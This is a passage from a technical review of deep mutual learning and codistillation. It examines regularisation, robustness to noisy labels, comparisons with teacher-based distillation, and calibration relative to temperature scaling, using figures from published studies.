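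A further deduction shows what this can do to the entropy. A network can enlarge or shrink all its logits together by scaling its last layer. Once training has settled, no such change lowers the loss, so for each peer the average of $\sum_j z_j g_j$ over the training data must be zero. For any target $t$, the quantity $\sum_j z_j (p_j - t_j)$ equals the cross-entropy against $t$ minus the entropy of $p$. Adding the conditions for the two peers and simplifying gives

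$$\bar{H} = \bar{L} + a\bar{D}$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the peers' average entropy, $\bar{L}$ their average label loss and $\bar{D}$ the average KL divergence between them, all on the training data. Weight decay adds another positive term to the right-hand side.

The predictions of two peers that have settled can thus stay soft only if the peers still fail to fit the labels, still disagree with each other, or have a penalty on their weights. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) report some evidence of lasting disagreement in *Rényi Divergence Deep Mutual Learning*. They tracked the losses of several networks during training and found that the label loss kept falling, while the loss for differing from the peer stayed bounded but did not disappear. The figure of 1.71 alone cannot show how much each cause contributes. The mimicry loss does not guarantee this value in general, so a larger network or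 a longer run could end up much more confident.

### How strong is the regularisation?

Sodhani and colleagues found the clearest signs that codistillation acts as a regulariser. In their experiments, the weights of codistilled networks stayed closer to their random starting values. On ImageNet, these networks also had a higher training loss than networks from ordinary distributed training, but nearly the same accuracy on new images.

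To reach this accuracy, they had to reduce weight decay from 5 × 10⁻⁴ (one passage of their appendix says 10⁻⁴) to 10⁻⁵ at the first cut in the learning rate, and to zero at the second. For a translation model, they removed label smoothing, another common regulariser. This substitution is what we would expect if the regularisation explanation is right.

They also deliberately increased overfitting by training a ResNet-50 on smaller and smaller fractions of ImageNet, with proportionally more passes through the data. The advantage of codistillation grew as the amount of data decreased. On a small translation dataset of 153,000 sentence pairs, codistillation lowered the validation NLL from 2.37 to 2.31.

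However, their mimicry loss was the squared difference between logits, not a KL divergence. When both peers are almost certain, the KL pull nearly vanishes, but the pull of the squared difference still depends on the gap between the logits. Standard DML may therefore not need the same reduction in weight decay that they needed.

Huang and colleagues made the strength of the pull adjustable. They replaced KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which has a parameter $\alpha$:

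$$D_\alpha(p_2 \,\|\, p_1) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_k p_{2,k}^{\alpha}\, p_{1,k}^{1-\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence, so standard DML is a special case. For any two distributions, the divergence never decreases as $\alpha$ increases. Its derivative with respect to the first network's logits is $p_1 - w$, where $w$ is proportional to $p_2^{\alpha} p_1^{1-\alpha}$. The table applies this formula to the same two peers as before. A positive derivative means that training lowers the logit.

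| $\alpha$ | Divergence | Derivative for peer 1's three logits | True-class derivative, both peers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.08, −0.05, −0.03 | −0.05 |
| 1 (KL) | 0.17 | 0.20, −0.12, −0.08 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.55, −0.24, −0.30 | 0.28 |

Raising $\alpha$ strengthens the mimicry loss's pull on some classes more than others. Between $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the pull on the second class doubles, while the pull on the third class, to which peer 1 assigned very little probability, nearly quadruples. The peers' pulls also no longer cancel. In this example, $\alpha = 2$ lowers the pair's combined true-class logits, which softens the pair's predictions for as long as the peers disagree.

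Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. With larger $\alpha$, the label loss on the training data fell more slowly, and the loss on test data rose less late in training. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 trained alone reached 76.26% accuracy, while two trained together reached 77.14% and 77.24% with standard DML, and 78.31% and 78.50% with $\alpha = 2$. But a pair of GoogLeNets did best with standard DML, and the best value of $\alpha$ varied across datasets and architectures. The reported error ranges come from resampling the last epochs of training, so they don't measure how much results vary between runs.

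Mutual learning raised the accuracy of a network with about two million weights from 63.54% to about 64.5% when classifying questions from Yahoo! Answers. A much simpler model, fastText, stayed at 65.65%. Regularisation would explain the difference, since a simple model has less capacity to overfit. Shared information would also explain it, because two copies of a simple model probably learn nearly the same thing and have little to exchange.

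### Comparison with targets that ignore the input

Label smoothing and entropy penalties also soften predictions, but without a peer. Label smoothing takes a small share of the target from the true class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With a share of 0.1 and 100 classes, the true class gets 0.901 and every other class 0.001, whatever the picture shows. An entropy penalty, also called a confidence penalty, adds a loss term that rewards high entropy without favoring any particular wrong class. A peer, by contrast, might give "fox" more probability than "bus" for one picture and less for another.

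Anil and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. While training a language model, they replaced the peer's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and separately with the overall frequency of each word or word fragment. Codistillation did better than both. It reached ordinary training's best validation error in half as many steps, and its learning curve was close to that of an average of two independently trained networks. The extra GPUs do not explain this, since they had not helped ordinary training.

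In their main experiment, Anil and colleagues trained the two peers on different random parts of the data. When they gave both peers the same data, codistillation was only slightly better than ordinary training. Most of the benefit therefore came from what each peer had learned from text the other had not seen.

All peers in DML see the same examples, so the slight gain with shared data is the closer comparison. It suggests that differences in starting weights alone provide little information. But the language model saw only a small fraction of a vast dataset and never returned to the same text, so it had little opportunity to overfit. Zhang and colleagues' networks went through 50,000 images 200 times, which leaves much more overfitting for regularisation to reduce. The peers may also memorise different examples in different ways.

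In *Not All Knowledge Is Created Equal*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained ResNet-34s on CIFAR-100, a small dataset, after changing 40% of the labels at random. Mutual learning raised accuracy from 51.53% to 53.63% for networks that already used label smoothing, and from 50.06% to 53.18% for those with a confidence penalty. These gains suggest that mutual learning does more than soften predictions, since both methods already do that.

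Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Convergence*, asked the same question about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They trained pairs of game-playing agents to match each other's choices and tested them on levels they had not seen. In their example, an agent has to collect coins. If the coins in its training levels are always on the right when the background is red, it may learn to go right whenever it sees red. A peer that has seen coins on both sides of a red background will not have learned this rule, so matching that peer discourages the mistake.

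The paired agents did better than single ones in all 16 games. Each paired agent also received information from its peer's separate play, so Xie and colleagues doubled the single agent's size, batch size and amount of play, but it still did worse. They then froze the part of each network that processes the image and briefly trained a new decision layer on top. In the game *bigfish*, this layer scored 22.67 using the paired agents' features and 0.19 using a single agent's. The mimicry loss, which pulls the paired agents toward each other, helped less when its weight was too high. In one set of runs on *bigfish*, the score rose from 0.26 without the loss to 16.11 at a moderate weight, then fell to 7.69 at a weight of 10.

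Xie and colleagues describe the effect as regularisation against irrelevant features. But in the coin example, the peer prevents overfitting because it has information the agent lacks, that the background does not matter. *Twin Network Augmentation* (2024) gives a similar account for spiking neural networks, which communicate in pulses. It says that training with a twin offers several views of the same data and makes a network less dependent on the features its starting weights happened to favour. Regularisation and learning from a peer's information are therefore not strict alternatives. A peer specifically discourages features and predictions it does not share, whereas penalties on weights or confidence discourage extreme solutions in general.

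### Can peers reinforce each other's errors?

If a peer corrects only the mistakes it does not share, two peers that make the same mistake could reinforce it in each other. Zhang and colleagues called this danger groupthink, but argued that the label loss is the main influence on training, so the cohort cannot drift arbitrarily far from the truth. Their argument depends on the labels being right, and experiments with deliberately wrong labels show what happens when many are not.

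In *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression*, Sarfraz, Arani and Zonooz (2020) replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random classes and tested on correct labels. They trained a small wide ResNet alone and in a pair, with five random seeds for each setting.

| Share of labels replaced | Trained alone (%) | DML (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.95 | 94.38 |
| 20% | 79.44 | 85.63 |
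| 40% | 64.47 | 76.33 |
| 60% | 47.84 | 59.89 |

The reported results are for the better peer of each pair, as judged on the test data. This slightly favors DML, but gains of 6 to 12 points are far too large to be explained by that choice. DML helped much more when labels were wrong than when they were correct. Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "truck". A network trained alone has only that label to learn from and eventually memorises it. A peer that has not yet memorised the picture still assigns a high probability to "cat" because it has been trained on many other cat pictures, and this prediction counteracts the wrong label.

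Li and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit on CIFAR-100. With 40% of the labels wrong, mutual learning raised the accuracy of a plain ResNet-34 from 47.20% to 51.42%. Networks that gradually correct their own training labels reached 62.75% on their own, but only 59.26% when each also learned from its peer's corrected label for every example. When each network shared corrected labels only for examples where its prediction was confident (had low entropy), accuracy rose to 67.26%, and to 68.29% when this rule became stricter during training. With 60% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 36.18% when the networks shared all their corrected labels and 54.34% when they shared only the confident ones.

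Groupthink is thus a real risk under some conditions. When networks rewrite their own labels, the labels no longer provide the independent check that Zhang and colleagues' reply depends on. Li and colleagues' remedy leaves out the softest predictions, which conflicts with the idea that a peer is useful because its predictions are soft. When labels are unreliable, high entropy may indicate confusion more than knowledge of which classes are similar.

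A network can learn from a peer whose answer is wrong. In *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation* (2026), a language model learned from pairs of attempted solutions to mathematics problems. Its average score on a set of competition problems rose from 19.07 to 43.43 even when both solutions in each pair ended in a wrong answer. According to the paper, this is evidence that the local probabilities in an unverified solution can guide learning. This may be because a solution can contain many good steps before it goes wrong.

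Mutual learning handles random label errors better than systematic ones, such as annotators regularly mistaking one species for another, because random errors follow no pattern that two networks would both learn. If two peers learn the same systematic mistake, their predictions agree, so the mimicry loss is zero and cannot correct them. Li and colleagues tested systematic errors by moving labels to a neighbouring class, but they did not include plain mutual learning in those comparisons.

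## How does it differ from distillation by a trained teacher?

Offline distillation and DML use nearly the same loss. In offline distillation, the targets come from a trained teacher that stays fixed, while in DML they come from peer networks that are still being trained.

### Targets, direction and cost

In offline distillation, the student learns from fixed targets produced by a trained network, which is usually larger. In DML, the targets come from the network's peers and sharpen as those peers learn. Unlike a fixed teacher, a large network in a DML cohort also learns from the smaller ones, which can help or harm it.

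*A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes online distillation as training in a single stage, without a large pretrained model. This often takes less computation, mainly because the partner network is smaller. Lan and colleagues report that training a ResNet-32 with a ResNet-110 teacher takes 6.43 × 10⁸ operations, compared with 2.76 × 10⁸ for a DML pair of ResNet-32s. The ResNet-110 accounts for 5.05 × 10⁸ of the larger figure, and by the same count a DML pair of a ResNet-32 and a ResNet-110 would also take 6.43 × 10⁸. The teacher-student figure excludes running the trained teacher on every mini-batch while the student learns. However, one teacher can serve any number of students, and someone may already have trained it, whereas DML needs a new cohort for each new student.

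### Designs in between

Lan and colleagues' method, ONE (On-the-Fly Native Ensemble), builds a teacher inside a single network. The network has several branches that share the lower layers but have separate upper layers. A small gate gives each branch a weight, and the weighted sum of the branches' logits becomes the teacher. Every branch learns from the labels and from this teacher, which also learns from the labels. After training, the user keeps one branch and discards the others. With three branches, training ResNet-32 takes 2.28 × 10⁸ operations, fewer than training two separate networks.

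ONE reduced ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 to 21.62%, compared with 24.10% for DML, but ONE had three branches and DML only two peers. Wu and Gong (2020), in *Peer Collaborative Learning for Online Knowledge Distillation*, compared ONE with three branches to DML with three peers, and the errors for ResNet-110 were closer, at 21.60% for ONE and 22.14% for DML. Across six architectures on CIFAR-100, ONE did better on three and DML on the other three. The ensemble teacher has no clear advantage in accuracy over separate peers, though it saves computation.

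*Online Knowledge Distillation via Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) kept the networks separate but replaced their individual targets with one combined target. Its method, KDCL, also gives each network a differently distorted copy of the image. The paper tested four ways of combining the predictions. The simplest uses the logits of the network with the lowest label loss on that image. Another, MinLogit, shifts each network's logits so that the true class is at zero, then takes the lowest value across the networks for every other class.

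Suppose two peers give logits (4, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 2), and the first class is correct. Subtracting the true class's logit gives (0, −2, −4) and (0, −4, −2), and taking the minimum for each class gives the combined target (0, −4, −4). At temperature 1, this target gives the true class a probability of 0.965, compared with 0.867 from each peer. A MinLogit target is always at least as confident in the true class as the most confident peer. This guards against passing on mistakes, but it also removes some of the softness that DML is supposed to provide. Guo, Wang and colleagues reported accuracy but did not report calibration.

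Another compromise is to train both networks but pause the larger one whenever its predictions differ too much from the smaller one's, as Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) do in *Switchable Online Knowledge Distillation*. The larger network is in effect a fixed teacher until the smaller one catches up. The pauses also save time. Training a MobileNetV2 with a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet took 9.77 hours on one GPU with this method, compared with 13.43 for DML and 14.99 for KDCL.

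| Method | Source of the targets | Do the targets move? | Direction of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation | A trained network | No | Teacher to student |
| Switchable distillation | The other network | The larger network's targets stop during pauses | Both ways, except during pauses |
| KDCL | One combination of all the networks' predictions | Yes | Among all the networks |
| ONE | A weighted ensemble of branches | Yes | Among branches, through the ensemble |
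| DML | Each of the other peers | Yes | Both ways |

### The original comparison and its fairness

Zhang and colleagues compared DML with offline distillation in their preprint. For each pair of networks, they first trained one alone and used it as a fixed teacher for the other, then trained the same two together. The CIFAR-100 figures are accuracies and the Market-1501 figures are mAP scores.

| Dataset | Student | Partner | Student alone | Fixed teacher | DML |
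|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | WRN-28-10 | 68.99 | 69.48 | 70.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | MobileNet | 68.99 | 69.12 | 71.10 |
| Market-1501 | MobileNet | InceptionV1 | 46.07 | 49.11 | 52.87 |
| Market-1501 | MobileNet | MobileNet | 46.07 | 45.16 | 51.26 |

Deep mutual learning (DML) outperformed distillation by a trained teacher in every comparison. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a pretrained teacher is unnecessary and that a teacher network teaches better when it also learns from its student.

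However, the fixed teachers did surprisingly badly. A WRN-28-10 with about seventy times as many weights as its student raised the student's accuracy by only half a point, and a student taught by a trained MobileNet did worse than one trained alone. On Market-1501, the preprint reported a score of 49.11 for a MobileNet with a fixed InceptionV1 teacher, which is lower than the 50.15 that the published version of the paper reported for a MobileNet trained alone.

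One likely reason is the temperature. The preprint does not give a temperature or a loss weight for the distilled students, and its DML loss has neither. If the fixed teachers were also used at temperature 1, this probably hurt the distilled students more than the peers. A large network that has finished training puts nearly all the probability on one class for each training image. If its logits for an image are (10, 4, 2), its probabilities are 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0003, which give the student hardly more information than the label. At temperature 3, they become 0.83, 0.11 and 0.06. A peer's predictions are softer for a long period before they become this concentrated, so they can be useful targets without a raised temperature.

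Later studies reported much larger accuracy gains from fixed teachers. Guo, Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 2 on CIFAR-100, and Wu and Gong used 3. The table shows ResNet-32's accuracy on that dataset in the three studies, with Wu and Gong's error rates converted to accuracies.

| Study | Fixed teacher | Student alone | Distilled | DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 68.99 | 69.48 | 70.73 |
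| Guo, Wang and colleagues | WRN-16-2 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Wu and Gong | ResNet-110 | 71.28 | 73.77 | 73.68 |

Fixed teachers added about half a point in the original study but 2.5 and 3.4 points in the later ones, where DML's lead disappeared. Wu and Gong's comparison is not perfectly matched, because their DML cohort was three ResNet-32s without the ResNet-110. Lan and colleagues also found the two methods about equal, with errors of 28.83% for the distilled network and 29.03% for DML, but they took the DML figure from earlier work.

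On ImageNet, Guo, Wang and colleagues found that offline distillation improved a ResNet-18 more than DML did. The ResNet-18 reached 71.2% accuracy when trained alone, 71.7% in DML with a ResNet-50, and 72.1% with the ResNet-50 as a fixed teacher. DML also lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.8% to 75.8%. With KDCL's MinLogit target, both networks improved, to 73.1% and 77.8%. The claim that DML beats a trained teacher therefore depends on a weak baseline, and the later results show only that it often does about as well.

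DML can still improve two networks with less training. In Guo, Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, WRN-16-2 improved from 72.2% to 74.5% when it learned from a fixed ResNet-32, even though that teacher was less accurate than WRN-16-2 itself. With DML, it reached 74.8%. Improving both networks offline would take four training runs, because each would have to be trained alone and then again as a student, whereas DML trains each network once.

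Two-way transfer may also help the smaller network. Qian and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-32 and a WRN-16-2, using their switching method. The ResNet-32 reached 72.72% accuracy when the WRN-16-2 learned from the labels alone, and 73.47% when the WRN-16-2 also learned from the ResNet-32. This fits Zhang and colleagues' idea that a network becomes a better teacher by learning from its student, but the gain is less than one percentage point and comes from one pair of networks on one dataset.

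### When the peers are badly matched or unstable

Mutual learning harmed a large network on CIFAR-100, as it had ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Qian and colleagues trained a MobileNet, a WRN-16-2 and a much larger WRN-16-10 together. The MobileNet improved from 58.65% to 63.75%, but the WRN-16-10 fell from 79.45% to 77.82%. Guo, Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to conflicting targets, since a weak peer's predictions often contradict both the strong network's predictions and the label. A fixed teacher can't be harmed this way because it isn't trained on its student's predictions.

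A strong partner can also help the weak network less. When Qian and colleagues paired a ResNet-20 with wider and wider partners, its accuracy in DML rose at first and then fell sharply with the widest, WRN-16-8. The larger network fits the training labels faster, so its probabilities soon approach the labels, and the mimicry loss then adds no information beyond the label loss. Offline distillation had the same problem in their experiments, so training the networks together does not solve it.

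Mutual learning does not always help, even between identical peers. In Wu and Gong's experiments, DML raised ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.01% to 5.47%, although it lowered the same network's error on CIFAR-100. They suspected that errors accumulate as peers learn from each other, so they took the targets from a running average of each peer's weights, which changes much more slowly than the peer itself. They tested this in a branched network that already had an ensemble teacher. Adding ordinary mutual learning between the branches hardly changed the network's error on CIFAR-100 (21.19% to 21.09%), while adding the averaged targets reduced it to 20.02%. Slower-changing targets may be better, but Wu and Gong also used the averaged weights at test time, which could explain part of the gain.

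The only report of collapse comes from a blog article by the IT company inovex, which is weaker evidence than the published studies. In its experiments, ResNet-18s were trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With one choice of optimiser and learning rate, some peers fell to the accuracy of random guessing and never recovered, while the others were still trained to match them. The best peer averaged 82.6% accuracy, compared with more than 89% for both ordinary training and offline distillation. A different optimiser and a lower learning rate with a gradual start prevented the collapse, but DML still did no better than ordinary training. One dataset and two settings cannot show how common such failures are, but they illustrate a risk specific to moving targets, which is that the other networks keep learning from a peer that has failed during training.

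### When no teacher exists

These comparisons assume that a good teacher is available or worth training. In *A Collaborative Distillation Framework for Graph Neural Networks*, Agbaje, Mitra and colleagues (2026) considered cases without such a teacher. Graph neural networks classify items such as research papers by combining each item's features with those of linked items. Agbaje and colleagues trained pairs of small graph neural networks with the DML loss and tested whether this improved accuracy.

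Plain mutual learning raised average accuracy in 11 of 18 combinations of network pair and dataset, lowered it in six and left one unchanged. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 2.0, and many were smaller than the spread between runs. Agbaje and colleagues warned that matching peers can make predictions overconfident, and tried to prevent this by penalizing confidence. The penalty often improved accuracy, but they did not measure its effect on calibration.

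The trained networks then served as fixed teachers for a simpler network that ignores the links. On Cora, a set of linked research papers, this network reached 70.10% alone and 86.01% with a teacher that had trained without peers. It reached 86.18% with a teacher from plain mutual learning and 87.66% with one from the best variant. Adding a teacher therefore raised the score by about 16 points, and training that teacher with peers added at most 1.65 more. The teacher probably helped so much because it had used the links, which were not available to the student. Peers trained on the same data have no such advantage over one another.

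### Where a student's calibration comes from

In *Calibration Transfer via Knowledge Distillation*, Hebbalaguppe, Baranwal and colleagues (2024) asked whether a student can inherit its teacher's calibration as well as its accuracy. They trained WRN-40-2 on CIFAR-100 with several methods meant to improve calibration, then used each version as a fixed teacher for two students: WRN-40-1, which has a quarter as many weights as the teacher, and a MobileNetV2 of about the teacher's size.

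Most of these methods change the loss. MDCA, for example, penalises a network when the average probability it gives a class over a mini-batch differs from that class's share of the labels. MixUp instead trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. All figures in the table are ECEs in percent.

| Teacher's training | Teacher | WRN-40-1 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 11.16 | 7.76 |
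| Plain cross-entropy | 13.04 | 15.18 | 6.05 |
| CPC loss | 10.70 | 9.02 | 3.64 |
| MMCE loss | 5.62 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| MixUp | 4.76 | 1.21 | 2.94 |
| AdaFocal loss | 2.24 | 1.19 | 2.44 |
| MDCA loss | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.52 |

WRN-40-1 students were better calibrated when their teachers were better calibrated. The pattern was weaker for MobileNetV2 but still visible. Distillation alone does not always improve calibration. WRN-40-1 was worse calibrated with an uncalibrated teacher than with no teacher, though the same teacher slightly improved MobileNetV2's calibration. On CIFAR-10, learning from an uncalibrated copy of itself reduced MobileNetV2's ECE from 3.30% to 0.99%.

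The drop from 11.16% to 0.98% overstates the teacher's contribution. Without a teacher, WRN-40-1 reached 1.35% when trained directly with the MDCA loss, 1.30% with label smoothing and 2.57% with temperature scaling. The gap between 0.98% and 1.30% or 1.35% is too small to mean much when measured with binned ECE. The teacher more clearly improved accuracy, which was 71.07% with the MDCA teacher and 68.51% with the MDCA loss applied directly.

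Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also offer a proof, for linear networks and two classes, that a calibrated teacher produces a calibrated student. The proof uses a weaker definition of calibration than usual, requiring only that the average predicted probability of a class equal that class's share of the examples. Suppose a model predicts a 0.9 probability of being positive for half of the examples, of which 70% are positive, and 0.1 for the other half, of which 30% are positive. The average prediction and the share of positives are both 0.5, so the model meets this definition, but its confidence is 20 percentage points too high on every prediction. The evidence that calibration transfers from teacher to student therefore comes from the experiments.

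In *BD-KD*, Amara, Sepahvand and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of the two kinds of distillation on calibration. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-20 had an ECE of 12.07% with a fixed WRN-16-8 teacher and 4.29% with a WRN-16-8 peer in DML. With a WRN-16-6 as the teacher or peer, the figures were 11.93% and 4.79%. They attribute the difference to the student copying the confidence of a large, overconfident teacher. This explanation agrees with Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' result for WRN-40-1.

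The gap is large, but the baseline is questionable. Amara and colleagues list accuracy figures for offline distillation that match those Qian and colleagues reported for networks trained on labels alone. The ECE baseline may also come from such networks, although the text describes it as a distilled student. The comparison didn't include a well-calibrated teacher, and including one could have reversed the result.

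In distillation, you can calibrate the teacher and check it on held-out data before any student learns from it. The peers in a DML cohort start untrained, so you can't calibrate them in advance. They learn to fit the labels and agree with one another, but neither goal requires their confidence to match their accuracy on new images. You could add a calibration loss such as MDCA to every peer, but the improvement would then come from that loss and not from mutual learning.

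Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue similarly that PSKD, which trains a network on its own predictions from one epoch earlier, provides uncalibrated targets until the network itself is calibrated. PSKD still reduced ECE from 11.16% to 3.73% for WRN-40-1, but only from 7.76% to 6.95% for MobileNetV2. Uncalibrated moving targets can thus reduce overconfidence by softening predictions, but they do not determine how much softening a network needs.

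## Does mutual learning improve the calibration of each network?

A single network trained with plain DML is usually better calibrated than one trained on labels alone. Temperature scaling improves calibration more, with much less computation. Both findings come from a handful of studies, all on image classification. In 2022, five years after the original DML preprint, Amara and colleagues believed they were the first to report how online distillation affects calibration.

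### DML compared with training on labels alone

The most useful figures are in *Improving Accuracy and Calibration via Differentiated Deep Mutual Learning* (Han Liu and colleagues, CVPR 2025). Liu and colleagues proposed a modified form of DML and compared it with plain DML, so they had no reason to overstate plain DML's performance. *Accurate and Reliable Predictions with Mutual-Transport Ensemble* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of the work, describes the settings. They held out 5,000 training images for validation and trained each network for 350 epochs in mini-batches of 100. The main network was a ResNet34 or ResNet50, and its peer was a smaller ResNet18. The 2025 tables repeat several results from the preprint, so the same settings, including the ResNet18 peer, probably apply to plain DML.

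The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percent, for the main network alone. "Labels" means training with ordinary cross-entropy.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, labels | Accuracy, DML | ECE, labels | ECE, DML | ECE, labels plus temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 94.53 | 94.84 | 2.26 | 1.26 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 94.70 | 94.10 | 2.68 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
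| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet34 | 54.73 | 56.44 | 7.63 | 3.78 | 1.92 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet50 | 54.38 | 56.50 | 6.14 | 2.52 | 1.62 |

DML cut the ECE by 44% to 60%. It also raised accuracy in three of the four cases, but ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.6 points. Adding a third network to the cohort made little difference to calibration. It lowered ResNet34's ECE from 1.26% to 1.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.78% to 3.24% on Tiny-ImageNet.

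The published tables also have a "Baseline" row, separate from the cross-entropy row, with worse calibration. Its ECEs are 3.23% and 2.95% on CIFAR-10 and 9.03% and 7.53% on Tiny-ImageNet. The 2024 preprint lists the same CIFAR-10 figures under "Cross-Entropy", so both rows seem to describe networks trained on labels alone. The measured benefit of DML depends on which row it is compared with. For ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, DML lowered the ECE by 1.00 point compared with the cross-entropy row and by 1.97 points compared with "Baseline". Its accuracy was 0.31 points higher than in the cross-entropy row and 0.19 points lower than in "Baseline". The cross-entropy row is the better comparison here because its accuracies are identical to those in the temperature-scaling row, which means the temperature was fitted to the same networks.

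On CIFAR-100, the preprint reports ECEs of 8.81% for ResNet34 and 10.39% for ResNet50 with cross-entropy. The group's own method had ECEs of 0.65% and 0.86%. The DML results appear only in a graph, where DML is about as accurate as the group's method but less well calibrated. The other CIFAR-100 figures for plain DML are ECEs of 4.29% and 4.79%, which Amara and colleagues measured for a ResNet20, but their baseline is doubtful, as explained earlier.

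### Lower confidence or higher accuracy?

An overconfident network becomes better calibrated if its confidence falls or its accuracy rises. If it is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the published figures are enough to work out the average confidence. For ResNet34 on Tiny-ImageNet, it would be 54.73 + 7.63 = 62.36% with cross-entropy and 56.44 + 3.78 = 60.22% with DML. The same calculation for all four cases gives these changes, in percentage points:

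| Dataset | Network | Change in accuracy | Change in average confidence | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | +0.31 | −0.69 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | −0.60 | −2.22 | −1.62 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet34 | +1.71 | −2.14 | −3.85 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet50 | +2.12 | −1.50 | −3.62 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, higher accuracy accounts for nearly half of ResNet34's improvement and more than half of ResNet50's. On CIFAR-10, DML lowered ResNet50's accuracy, and its ECE improved only because its confidence fell even more. If DML left a network underconfident in some bins, its confidence fell further than the table shows.

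### DML compared with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE in all four cases. The ECE with DML was 1.6 to 3.1 times as high. DML also takes much more computation because it trains a second network for the whole run, whereas temperature scaling fits one number to the predictions of an existing network.

Temperature scaling cannot make a network more accurate. On Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet34 had an accuracy of 56.44% and an ECE of 3.78% with DML, compared with 54.73% and 1.92% with temperature scaling. Someone who needs the most correct answers might reasonably prefer DML for its accuracy, but not for its calibration.

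DML should have an advantage over temperature scaling in calibration too, because a peer can soften some predictions more than others, while temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number. Suppose there are two classes, and a network is 95% confident on familiar pictures and right about 95% of the time. On confusing pictures, it is 90% confident but only 70% accurate. A temperature of 2.6 would correct its confidence on the confusing pictures, but it would also lower its confidence on familiar pictures to 76%, 19 points too low. If two peers agree on familiar pictures and disagree on confusing ones, the mimicry loss mainly softens the overconfident predictions.

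*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast classifiers, notes this limit of a single temperature. It suggests using separate temperatures for different classes or ranges of confidence, but warns that these need more validation data and can overfit. For example, in Liu and colleagues' results on Tiny-ImageNet, Dirichlet scaling, which has many more parameters than a single temperature, raised ResNet50's ECE from 6.14% to 10.08% and reduced its accuracy by 4.6 points.

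If DML softens predictions more selectively than temperature scaling, the benefit did not show up in ordinary ECE. Classwise ECE, which includes the secondary probabilities, gives a closer result:

| Dataset | Network | Labels | DML | Labels plus temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 0.00535 | 0.00332 | 0.00299 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.00615 | 0.00306 | 0.00319 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet34 | 0.00171 | 0.00161 | 0.00153 |
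| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet50 | 0.00164 | 0.00154 | 0.00153 |

DML was slightly better in one case and slightly worse in the other three. We might expect this if the peers improve one another's secondary probabilities but leave the top one too high. However, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

DML needs no held-out data in principle, because it works during training. Other methods share this advantage and do not need a peer. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence, so enlarging the logits reduces the loss by less. In the same experiments, it gave ECEs of 1.21% and 1.07% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as DML's 1.26% and 1.06%. On Tiny-ImageNet, its ECEs of 2.72% and 2.13% were lower than DML's, but its accuracy was also two to three points lower. Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025) build a soft target for each example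 from the network's own predictions. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) trains a network and a calibrator together in a single run and adds only one setting, the calibrator's learning rate.

Applying temperature scaling to a network trained with DML would keep DML's accuracy and show whether DML improves calibration in a way that a temperature cannot. If the DML network and the label-trained network had the same ECE after scaling, DML's effect on calibration would amount to a compute-heavy way of choosing a temperature. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet tables do not include this test, and Amara and colleagues did not compare their networks with temperature scaling at all.

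The result is hard to guess, because temperature scaling can make a network's calibration worse if its predictions are already soft. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the Brier score as its loss. Temperature scaling raised the network's ECE from 0.92% to 1.88%. The temperature is usually chosen to minimise NLL, and that value does not always minimise ECE.

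### Random variation and tuning

Liu and colleagues' tables give one figure for each method, with no spread over repeated runs. Other results suggest that the spread can be large. In the 2022 temperature-scaling paper, a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy had an ECE of 3.75% ± 1.32 points, while DML's improvement for the same architecture and dataset was 1.62 points. The spread was smaller for the wide ResNet in that paper, which had an ECE of 2.15% ± 0.18 points.

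Liu and colleagues' results also changed between the two versions of their work. For ResNet34 on Tiny-ImageNet, focal loss had an ECE of 1.19% in the preprint and 2.72% in the 2025 tables. A different random seed or setting could explain this 1.5-point difference, which is larger than DML's whole improvement for ResNet34 on CIFAR-10.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. DML lowered the ECE in all four cases, and temperature scaling always lowered it further. Temperature scaling reduced the wide ResNet's ECE from 2.15% to 0.93%, and independent work by Guo and colleagues in 2017 had found an even larger reduction on CIFAR-100.

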